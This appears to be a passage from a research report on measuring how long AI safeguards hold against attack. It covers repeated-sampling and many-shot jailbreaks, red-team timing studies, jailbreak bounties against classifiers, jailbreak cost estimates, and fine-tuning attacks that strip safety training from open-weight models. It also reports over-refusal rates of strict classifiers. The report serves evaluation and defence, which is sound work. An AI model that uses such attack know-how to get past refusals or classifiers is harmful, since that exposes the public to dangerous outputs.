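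If the exponent changes with the number of attempts, a measure that only delays failure can seem to do more. For example, the exponent without a safety measure might be 0.5 after 10 attempts and 1 after 100. With a measure that makes every failure take ten times as many attempts, the exponent is 0.5 after 100 attempts. A tester who compares the two models at 100 attempts sees the exponent halved and may wrongly conclude that the measure changed how failure grows. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing the exponents at the points where the same share remains unbroken, since a pure delay leaves them equal there.

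Circuit breaking is a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In *best of n jailbreaking*, an online discussion of the Hughes paper, a commenter notes that it changed the exponent "a bit" compared with an ordinary Llama 3 model. Circuit breaking may really differ in this way from the training in the many-shot study, but a delay could also produce a small change in the exponent.

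### Fitting a share that never fails

The remaining test estimates prevention and delay separately. It uses the formula for the levelling curve at the start of this report, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces to work on cancer survival by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. With s for the share that never fails, the formula is

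S(t) = s + (1 − s) × S₀(t).

Prevention raises s, and delay stretches S₀. A measure that does both and delays failure by a factor of k gives s + (1 − s) × S₀(t/k). *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* (Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this model in which each treatment or risk factor can affect the chance of a cure, the survival of uncured patients, or both. A safety tester could use the same model with the presence of a safeguard as the treatment.

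The difficulty is that the start of the curve contains almost no information about which of the two has changed. If S₀ begins with a hazard of h per attempt, then for small t

S(t) ≈ 1 − h × t × (1 − s)/k.

Only the ratio (1 − s)/k appears, so making half the requests immune looks the same at first as making every request take twice as long to break. For the table, we again assume that the share of requests still unbroken without a measure halves with every 100 attempts.

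| Attempts per request | Prevention: half the requests never fail | Delay: every request takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| 40 | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| 400 | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 3.1% |

At 40 attempts per request, a test with 200 requests would leave about 176 unbroken under one measure and 174 under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tester would need around 25,000 requests for each measure to tell them apart by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). At 400 attempts, about 45 requests for each would be enough. Increasing the number of attempts per request therefore settles the question with far less testing than adding requests.

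Statistical software will still estimate s from a short test, but the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of S₀. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. The cure models' early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction. In the tutorial's own example, a leukaemia trial, the curve keeps stepping down throughout the first year, but the full record of more than seven years ends in a long level stretch.

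Under one rule, the fitted model must put s above 2.5%, and survival at the end of the test among the cases that can fail must be less than 5% of survival among all cases. Meeting both conditions takes about 530 attempts per request for the prevention column in the table. If the measure also slowed the remaining failures by a factor of four, it would take about 2,100, because the test has to outlast the delay before it can measure prevention.

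Another approach uses the gap after the last failure. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on each of 200 requests and the last failure comes at attempt 700. The gap is 300 attempts long, so the tester counts the failures in the 300 attempts ending at attempt 700. If there were five, the formula from Mudunkotuwa and colleagues gives (1 − 5/200)²⁰⁰, or 0.6%, which is below the usual 5% limit and suggests that the test was long enough. If there were only two, the result is 13%, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

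This check indicates that a test was long enough more often than it should. It also assumes that every case that can fail does so by some definite time, which Yuen and Musta consider unrealistic. They instead ask whether the chance of a failure after the test ends is very small. That question makes more sense for jailbreaks, because luck can postpone a success for any length of time, but the tester still has to decide how small that chance must be.

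Biroli's study tried up to 10,000 variations per prompt, and under stricter judging, as many as 43 of 400 prompts never broke. A model with a never-fails share could count them as immune and put s at nearly 11%. Biroli's model instead gives every prompt some chance of failure and treats these 43 as censored trials, and it predicted the curve well. So a good fit with a positive s doesn't prove that any prompt is immune, because a group of prompts that are very hard to break can produce the same curve.

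The result also depends on the judge. With a lenient judge, the attack had broken even the hardest prompt for one Qwen model after roughly 100 attempts, so a tester would have concluded that the model prevents no failures. With a stricter judge, Biroli estimated that breaking the hardest prompt would take about 20,000 attempts. People who checked a sample agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's.

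### What the mechanism can add

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues begin with expert judgement, before looking at the curve. Doctors know from long experience that late relapses of some cancers are rare, which makes a level stretch in the curve more believable. Safety testers seldom have such long experience, but they can often find out how a measure works.

In the number game at the start of this report, for example, the developer could move the checking program somewhere the model can't edit it. That makes this failure impossible at any number of steps. A short test can then be enough, because it only has to show that the developer made the change correctly. A penalty for detected edits still leaves the model able to edit the program, so a short test can't show whether the cheating will return.

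Repeated sampling can get past a refusal, but it can't recover a fact that the model never learned and can't work out from what it does know. A model may lack a fact, for instance, because the developer filtered it out of the pretraining data. But an attacker who has the fact may be able to supply it in the prompt or train it back in. The model's ignorance therefore supports a claim of prevention only against attackers who don't already have the knowledge.

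Evidence from inside a model can show that a safeguard hides an ability. Biroli trained a simple predictor on one model's internal state just before it answered. The predictor explained 69% of the variation in how often different versions of the same prompt succeeded. Changing the internal state along the directions Biroli had identified also changed whether the model's answers were harmful. This suggests that safety training had blocked an ability without removing it, which is a reason to expect failures under enough pressure even if a short test finds none.

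An attack's mechanism can also help show whether developers are likely to prevent it or only delay it. Anil and colleagues thought many-shot jailbreaking probably uses the same process by which models learn ordinary tasks from examples in a prompt. If so, eliminating the vulnerability could damage that ability, and developers would be tempted to settle for a delay. Ackerman and Panickssery later reduced the attack's effect while their model kept its ability to learn harmless tasks from examples, so the vulnerability and the ability are at least partly separable.

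An explanation of the mechanism can be wrong, so the tester should derive a prediction from it and try to refute that prediction. If the developer has removed a flaw, even ten times as many attempts should produce no successes through it. A single confirmed success through the same flaw shows that the repair was incomplete, even if the curve had looked flat.

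## Timing attacks on adversarially trained and guarded models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran one of the few experiments that timed people breaking a safeguard before and after its developers strengthened it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which used a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, in which no character may be injured. One language model proposes sentences, and a classifier rejects those it scores as likely to contain an injury. The safeguard failed when the classifier accepted a sentence that contained an injury.

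### The injury classifier

The baseline classifier learned from about 166,000 snippets of fan fiction that people had labelled as injurious or harmless. Three rounds of adversarial training followed. Contractors first wrote about 1,500 snippets by hand, looking for injuries the classifier missed. The language model GPT-3 then reworded such snippets into about 12,500 more. Finally, contractors made about 4,900 with a search tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues added the new examples to the training data, removed an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep its size the same, and trained a new classifier.

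Each contractor was randomly assigned one of the four classifiers every day, without being told which, so that each classifier faced about the same number of hours of attack. Contractors differ in skill, so without random assignment one classifier might have faced weaker attackers than another. Two other people checked that each accepted sentence was injurious. The time per failure was the total time spent attacking a classifier, including hours that produced no successful attacks, divided by the number of successful attacks.

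A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The table gives the average number of minutes per failure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Attacker | Baseline classifier | After three rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| Using the search tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Training roughly doubled the time needed by attackers both with and without the tool. It added 24 minutes for attackers working by hand, but acquiring the tool then cut their time by 18 minutes. With the tool, an attacker facing the trained classifier needed only 1.3 times as long as someone working by hand against the baseline classifier, and given the intervals, the true ratio could be from about 1.05 to 1.6. A developer can truthfully report that training doubled the time to failure, but forecasting how long the classifier will resist real attackers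 also requires estimating what tools they will have.

The time contractors needed to find a failure also depends on what counted as one. They tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father was already dead. The failures they found in the trained classifier seemed somewhat milder than those in the baseline, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples from each. If training reduced serious failures more than mild ones, the doubling in time understates its benefit.

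Redwood's later reassessment gives little support to that hope. One Redwood researcher, using the tool, took about 40 minutes to get the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. Nobody had timed a search for such a blatant failure in the baseline classifier, so this result doesn't show whether training helped, only that such failures could still be found in under an hour.

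Redwood had hoped for a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell. It concluded that it fell well short, and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Training had not reduced failures on ordinary text either, as the baseline and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets in a random test. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples, which would help little against an attacker with a different style. It blamed the shortfall on small models and too few updates during the last round, and did not conclude that adversarial training was hopeless.

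Both classifiers used a very strict threshold, rejecting anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. They therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this mattered little because the story model could write another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be much less useful.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two commercial models released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and over seven hours to jailbreak the later one, which the Institute puts at about a 40-fold increase in expert effort. This comparison is far less precise than Redwood's because the Institute timed only one successful attack on each model, whereas Redwood's contractors produced many.

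If attacks succeed by luck at a constant rate, the time one attack takes is a very poor estimate of the average. The ratio of two such times will be more than 39 times too high in one comparison out of 40, and more than 39 times too low in another one out of 40. A measured ratio of 40 would then give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. The interval is much narrower if most of the seven hours went into work that every attacker would have to do, but there is no way to tell from one attack per model.

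The attackers also started from different positions. The ten minutes exclude the time somebody else had spent discovering the publicly known weakness, while the seven hours include developing a new jailbreak. The developers deserve credit if they had closed every publicly known weakness, but the factor of 40 combines the effect of that work with the difficulty of finding a new weakness.

The time needed also depends on the attackers' expertise, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. Its own testers had also become more skilled. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies says that the team responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the testers improved between the two tests, the later model would have held out even longer against the earlier testers, and the figure of 40 would understate the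 change. So some errors overstate the change and others understate it, and nobody can say which are larger.

Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and reports that it ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours among recent models from different companies. It also varied by topic on a single model, where the team needed about five hours to jailbreak requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Changing the topic therefore made nearly as much difference as the six months of progress, so a developer who quotes hours of resistance should say which topic they apply to.

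### The price of a first success

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaking models by attacking them all in the same way. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester composed another 500. The attacks were meant to get models to answer 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

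The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. They tested the models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

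| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of a first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206, but above $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581, but above $14,200 for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 in every domain |

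*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives a price of $24 for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattack requests, lower than the table's estimate of $206. The $24 appears to be the total spent on that domain divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which counts many variations on one idea as separate successes. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to pay to test whether it is reliable, so the $206 estimate is closer to the cost of a first success.

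To estimate it, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes combinations from the pool in random order. The attacker tries each on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests. The search stops at the first attack that passes. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is the smallest test that will wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 75% no more than 5% of the time, and will accept one with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. The expected cost is

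cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the short test, and V is the number of attacks in the pool. W is the sum of each attack's chance of passing both tests, so V/W is the average number of attacks the attacker has to try. R is a correction for similarity among the successful attacks. It equals 1 if they have nothing in common and is larger if they are near copies.

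Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the attacks pass the short test, and one in 100 passes both tests. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, for about 88 cents, and tries 100 attacks, for a total of about $88. If R is 2, the estimate doubles to $175. This correction is debatable, because someone drawing attacks at random from this pool would find a first success just as quickly if all the successes were alike. It makes more sense as an allowance for attackers whose own collection may not include the one idea that works.

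The dollar figures depend a good deal on the settings. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median across domains ranges from $285 to $979 as the short test grows from 3 requests to 30, and reaches $3,300 if the attacker skips the test. The models rank in the same order under all of these settings.

### What "above $14,200" means

When no attack succeeded, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, using the rule for tests without failures given earlier. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That conclusion is too strong, because the rule gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can succeed for much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and success came at a constant rate, an attacker who spent $1,000 would have a 7% chance of succeeding.

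The $14,200 limit may be too high. Timm and colleagues publish the same figure for an attacker who skips the short test and tries every attack on 103 requests. By their formula, that attacker should spend up to 13 times as much as one who uses the short test when almost nothing passes it. If $14,200 is the right limit without the short test, the limit with it could be as low as $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be clearly better defended than the other two models, but for chemical requests the results would establish only about a tenfold difference, not the more than hundredfold difference FAR.AI reports.

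The automated judge made jailbreaks look rarer than they were. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks, but missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal, and an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score 69% and not count. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked on every request would be expected to score about 67%.

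The judge's misses can't have been quite so even, because an older model, Grok 4.3, did yield ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the absence of any on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models, and the miss rates for Gemini and Grok were similar, at 25% and 23%. The rate for the best-defended models is unknown, because the 200 answers that people checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real successes for the judge to miss.

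The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and chooses attacks at random. Against Grok 4.5, however, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. Someone with that expert's experience might therefore succeed on the first or second try, for much less than the estimate.

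The leaderboard also excludes adaptive attacks, which use the model's answers to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, and automation has since reduced the time such work takes. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leaderboard is therefore a long censored trial against fixed techniques, and does not measure how soon an adaptive attacker would succeed.

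FAR.AI also points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others. For a chemical request that all four models could answer equally well, the relevant price is therefore Grok 4.5's $102, and stronger safeguards on Claude don't raise it.

### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

Of the safeguards considered here, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone the longest published human testing. They are separate models that check the user's prompts and the main model's answers, and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples, which another model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

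Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. To qualify, a jailbreak had to draw answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively participated over two months. Their total effort was estimated from usage logs and their own accounts at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted met the standard.

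Under the rule for tests without failures, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak implies that finding one takes at least 1,570 hours on average, or about 1,080 if the lowest estimate of the effort is right. But participants averaged only 26 hours each, so if a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours of learning, most of them had too little time to find one.

Sharma and colleagues set aside one apparently successful attack because it relied on a bug in the software around the classifiers, which let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had detected harm. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone, but a test of the whole system should count it as a failure, since the attacker gets the extra output whichever part is at fault.

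The prototype resisted attacks for a long time, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it considered borderline.

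All four successes came in the last two days of the week, which suggests that success depended on accumulated work. If effort had been spread evenly over the week and every hour had offered the same chance of success, the probability of this timing would have been less than 1%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort later in the week. The evidence therefore isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to distrust the figure of 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak.

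Participants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate people who kept triggering the classifiers and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The bounty did produce partial successes, with nine reports that contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to satisfy the grader with long replies or harmless-sounding versions of the questions. Redwood's contractors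 had similarly drifted towards borderline injuries. Testers paid for each success look for the easiest result that counts, so the time to failure measures how long they take to find one.

### Four generations of classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested each of four later systems with eight questions about weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

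| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Hours that successful attackers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100, for the one that answered all eight |
| A cheap classifier first, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 on average |
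| A check on the model's internal state, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 |

The oldest of these systems had the same basic design as the bounty prototype, but it refused only 0.07% of ordinary traffic. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got it to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. We can't tell how much of the drop from the prototype's thousands of hours came from fewer refusals and how much from better attacks, but the prototype's figure would have been badly wrong for this system.

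The vulnerability rate falls with each system, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in the newest one. They found one, but if the two systems were equally vulnerable, they would find one or none about 15% of the time. Combining the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of improvement. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest, a difference that chance would produce about 4.5% of the time. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the prize money between tests.

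The last column of the table leaves out everyone who never succeeded, so it does not measure time to failure. On the newest system, the one successful attacker needed 30 hours, but all the attackers together spent about 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest success on each of the other three systems took less than 30 hours. But the shortest of 13 success times will usually be lower than a single success time, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

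Nobody in the programme found an attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the programme found one for the previous system either, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. As with Redwood's search tool, a time measured with one group of attackers did not hold for a better-equipped group.

A successful attack may also be less useful to the attacker than it seems. Two attacks of the kind that worked on the oldest system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have received unreliable answers. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't count on it.

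The newest system is most convincing as a way to delay attackers when it is combined with bans. At a rate of one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 attempts, an attacker with only one account would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one before being banned, even if each attempt carried just a 0.1% chance of a ban.

### Whether computing power favours attack or defence

The results so far cover particular attackers and defenders at particular times. Whether delays will grow or shrink as both sides use more computing depends on how much each gains from it. If doubling the computing used for adversarial training more than doubles the computing attackers need to succeed as often as before, defence gains when both sides increase their computing at the same rate. If it less than doubles what attackers need, attack gains. For example, if the computing needed for an attack grows as the 0.6th power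 of the computing used for training, a tenfold increase in training means attackers need only about four times as much, so attackers who also have ten times as much computing are better off than before.

Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI found that attackers gained more than adversarially trained models did at the scales they tested. Larger models benefited more from the training, though, which might eventually favour defence.

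Size alone seems to help less. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard ability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

Using more compute for the safeguard itself is more promising. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. More training data also helped. These tests used a fixed set of attacks, so they can't measure how much longer an attacker who adapts would need.

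Better design has also greatly reduced the computing that defence requires. Cunningham and colleagues' newest system uses about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier that reads questions and answers together, and its vulnerability rate was no higher. Most of the saving comes from reusing calculations that the main model has already made, so that only about 5.5% of traffic needs the larger classifier. A provider has to check every exchange, including those of millions of harmless users, while an attacker needs computing only for the attack. A check that uses almost no computing per exchange leaves the provider room to add others.

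Progress of this kind may have changed some expert opinion. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as fairly pessimistic until recently about defences against people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible. FAR.AI's results give some reason for the change, since two of its four models resisted every fixed attack. But the attackers in that test did not adapt their attacks to the models, and more computing power would probably help them most with adapting.

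## Timing fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models

Anyone who holds a model's weights can keep training it, and no ban or patch can stop them. How long a safeguard lasts depends on the attacker's money, data and skill. Developers have reported safeguards that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers have usually needed far fewer to break them. Fine-tuning a small model for 10,000 steps costs only about $100 in computing.

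### Why further training erodes refusals

According to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), training on ordinary, harmless datasets makes models comply with more harmful requests, even when nobody is trying to remove their refusals. The effect is smaller than with harmful training data. Hosted models had the same problem, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own examples.

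A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offered a partial explanation, arguing that a model's safety rests largely on the first few tokens of its answer. A model usually goes on to refuse after opening with an apology and to help after opening with agreement. If safety training has mainly changed the opening, an attacker only has to change it back. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can do this by accident, because nearly all of the answers in them begin by helping.

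The same work proposes a way to fine-tune a model that keeps the opening tokens of its responses close to what they were before fine-tuning. This is useful to a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune without it.

A rough calculation shows how fast fine-tuning can remove even a very reliable refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 999 to 1, and each step of fine-tuning cuts those odds by 10%. After 66 steps, the odds are even. If the developer makes the refusal a thousand times more reliable, with odds of about a million to one, a jailbreak test would show an enormous improvement, but the attacker would need only 131 steps, about twice as many as before.

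Developers can also train a model to avoid harmful content later in its answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. The resulting models better resist attacks that get past the opening. That measurement involves no further training, though, so it doesn't show whether the suppression would outlast fine-tuning.

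### A claim of 5,000 steps

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applies adversarial training to this problem. Its method, TAR, first scrambles the model's internal response to texts on a dangerous subject, then trains the model for 750 rounds. Each round simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps, checks how well the safeguard has held, and adjusts the pre-attack weights to make such attacks less effective. The training also tries to preserve the model's other abilities.

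The researchers tested the method on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. The protected model scored 24.0% before any attack and an average of 31.3% after 28 fine-tuning attacks. Four other safeguards averaged between 57% and 60% after attack.

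Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that adversaries could not remove their safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Two of the 28 attacks ran for 5,000 steps and the other 26 for 1,000. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

The change was justified, because two of the 1,000-step attacks had succeeded. Both used a common, inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The quickest successful attack determines the time to failure, which is therefore at most 1,000 steps, even though the safeguard survived two longer attacks. These failures are hard to see in the average score of 31.3%, which is what would result if both successful attacks had brought the score back to 60% and the other 26 had averaged 29%.

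Another experiment suggests that the method delays relearning. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, then ran a real attack of 1,000 steps. The real attack stalled at first, and it stalled for longer when the simulated attacks had been longer. With 64-step simulated attacks, it was still stalled when the test ended, so that trial is censored and gives only a minimum length for the delay. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but "can eventually be circumvented".

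The protection also depended on which attacks the developers simulated. One type of attack switches between harmless and dangerous texts partway through. The score after this attack was 63.9% when the developers left it out of their simulations and 24.7% when they included it. The method did much less for refusals than for knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the protected model and 72.5% of the time on one with ordinary refusal training.

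### What happened when others repeated the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks with the original code on a model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. The original results were close to guessing for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. The best of the five new runs was above 60% for each attack.

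The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were probably accurate. But each came from a single run, and results vary widely between runs. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result. Suppose one run in five succeeds. A tester who runs the attack once will miss the weakness 80% of the time, while an attacker who repeats a 1,000-step attack until it works will need 5,000 steps on average. Randomness therefore lengthens the delay, but by far less than a tester might conclude from one failed run.

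Qi and colleagues then made the attack more reliable by slightly changing the training settings and using a common training program. TAR seemed to work largely by making an attacker's first few training steps unstable, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. With settings that avoided this instability, the attack consistently restored most of the lost score.

Qi and colleagues also questioned how much the 28 attacks showed. Twenty of them used the same dataset and differed only in their settings, so they provided little evidence of how the model would resist a different kind of attack. Including them all in the average also gave the two successful attacks very little weight. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case. They compare a good claim of tamper resistance to a safe's TL-15 rating, which specifies both the tools used to attack the safe and how long it resists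 them.

RepNoise, another safeguard, had a similar problem to TAR. Its developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the three settings they tried.

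The most informative experiment used training data that did not contain the forbidden knowledge. If a safeguard has removed some knowledge, unrelated text can't bring it back. Yet when Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on the texts its developers had wanted it to retain, it recovered much of its biosecurity score. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a better result, in which 800 steps of training on economics left the biosecurity score at 24.0%. A tester therefore has to try several kinds of unrelated data before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

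TAR also made the model much less useful. Its score on school-level maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Some of its apparent safety may therefore have come from general incompetence. A low score can also be misleading. An earlier release scored 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

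### Attacks tuned to each model

Hossain and colleagues used their toolkit to attack 21 open models in nine ways. Five of the models had extra defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one whose answers an automated grader scored as most harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than a tenth.

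Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. A few larger models were no more resistant, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

The limit on lost knowledge makes the failure event more realistic. Without it, the most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. Such a model complies with every request, but its answers may be too inaccurate to help, so counting it as a success would make the attack look easier than it is. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on the same knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

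A developer who tests a defence only against a weak attack could report near-complete protection, even if a stronger attack would defeat the defence. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. When they tuned a defence called Booster to resist this attack, the attacked model's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence in the experiment left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

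These results show that the safeguards fail but not when, because the toolkit reports the harm after each attack rather than the step at which the safeguard failed. On timing, Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues (2025). It found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred. If this pattern holds, a developer's own figure is probably at least several times too high when nobody else has tried to break the safeguard.

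### Scoring the whole attack

Two safeguards can end an attack in the same state although one lasted much longer. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test a model every 100 steps during an attack of 500 steps. At each step t they multiply its safety, which is the share of biosecurity questions it gets wrong, by its capability, which is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the resulting curve:

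TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt,

where T is the length of the attack. The scores they publish lie between 0 and 1, so they have evidently divided the area by T, which gives the average of the product over the attack.

Suppose the product is 0.5 while a safeguard holds and 0.2 afterwards. Over 500 steps, a model that breaks at step 400 averages 0.44, and one that breaks at step 50 averages 0.23. Testing only at the end would give both models 0.2. Unlike a single breaking point, the integral also captures the gradual decline and temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed observed in their tests.

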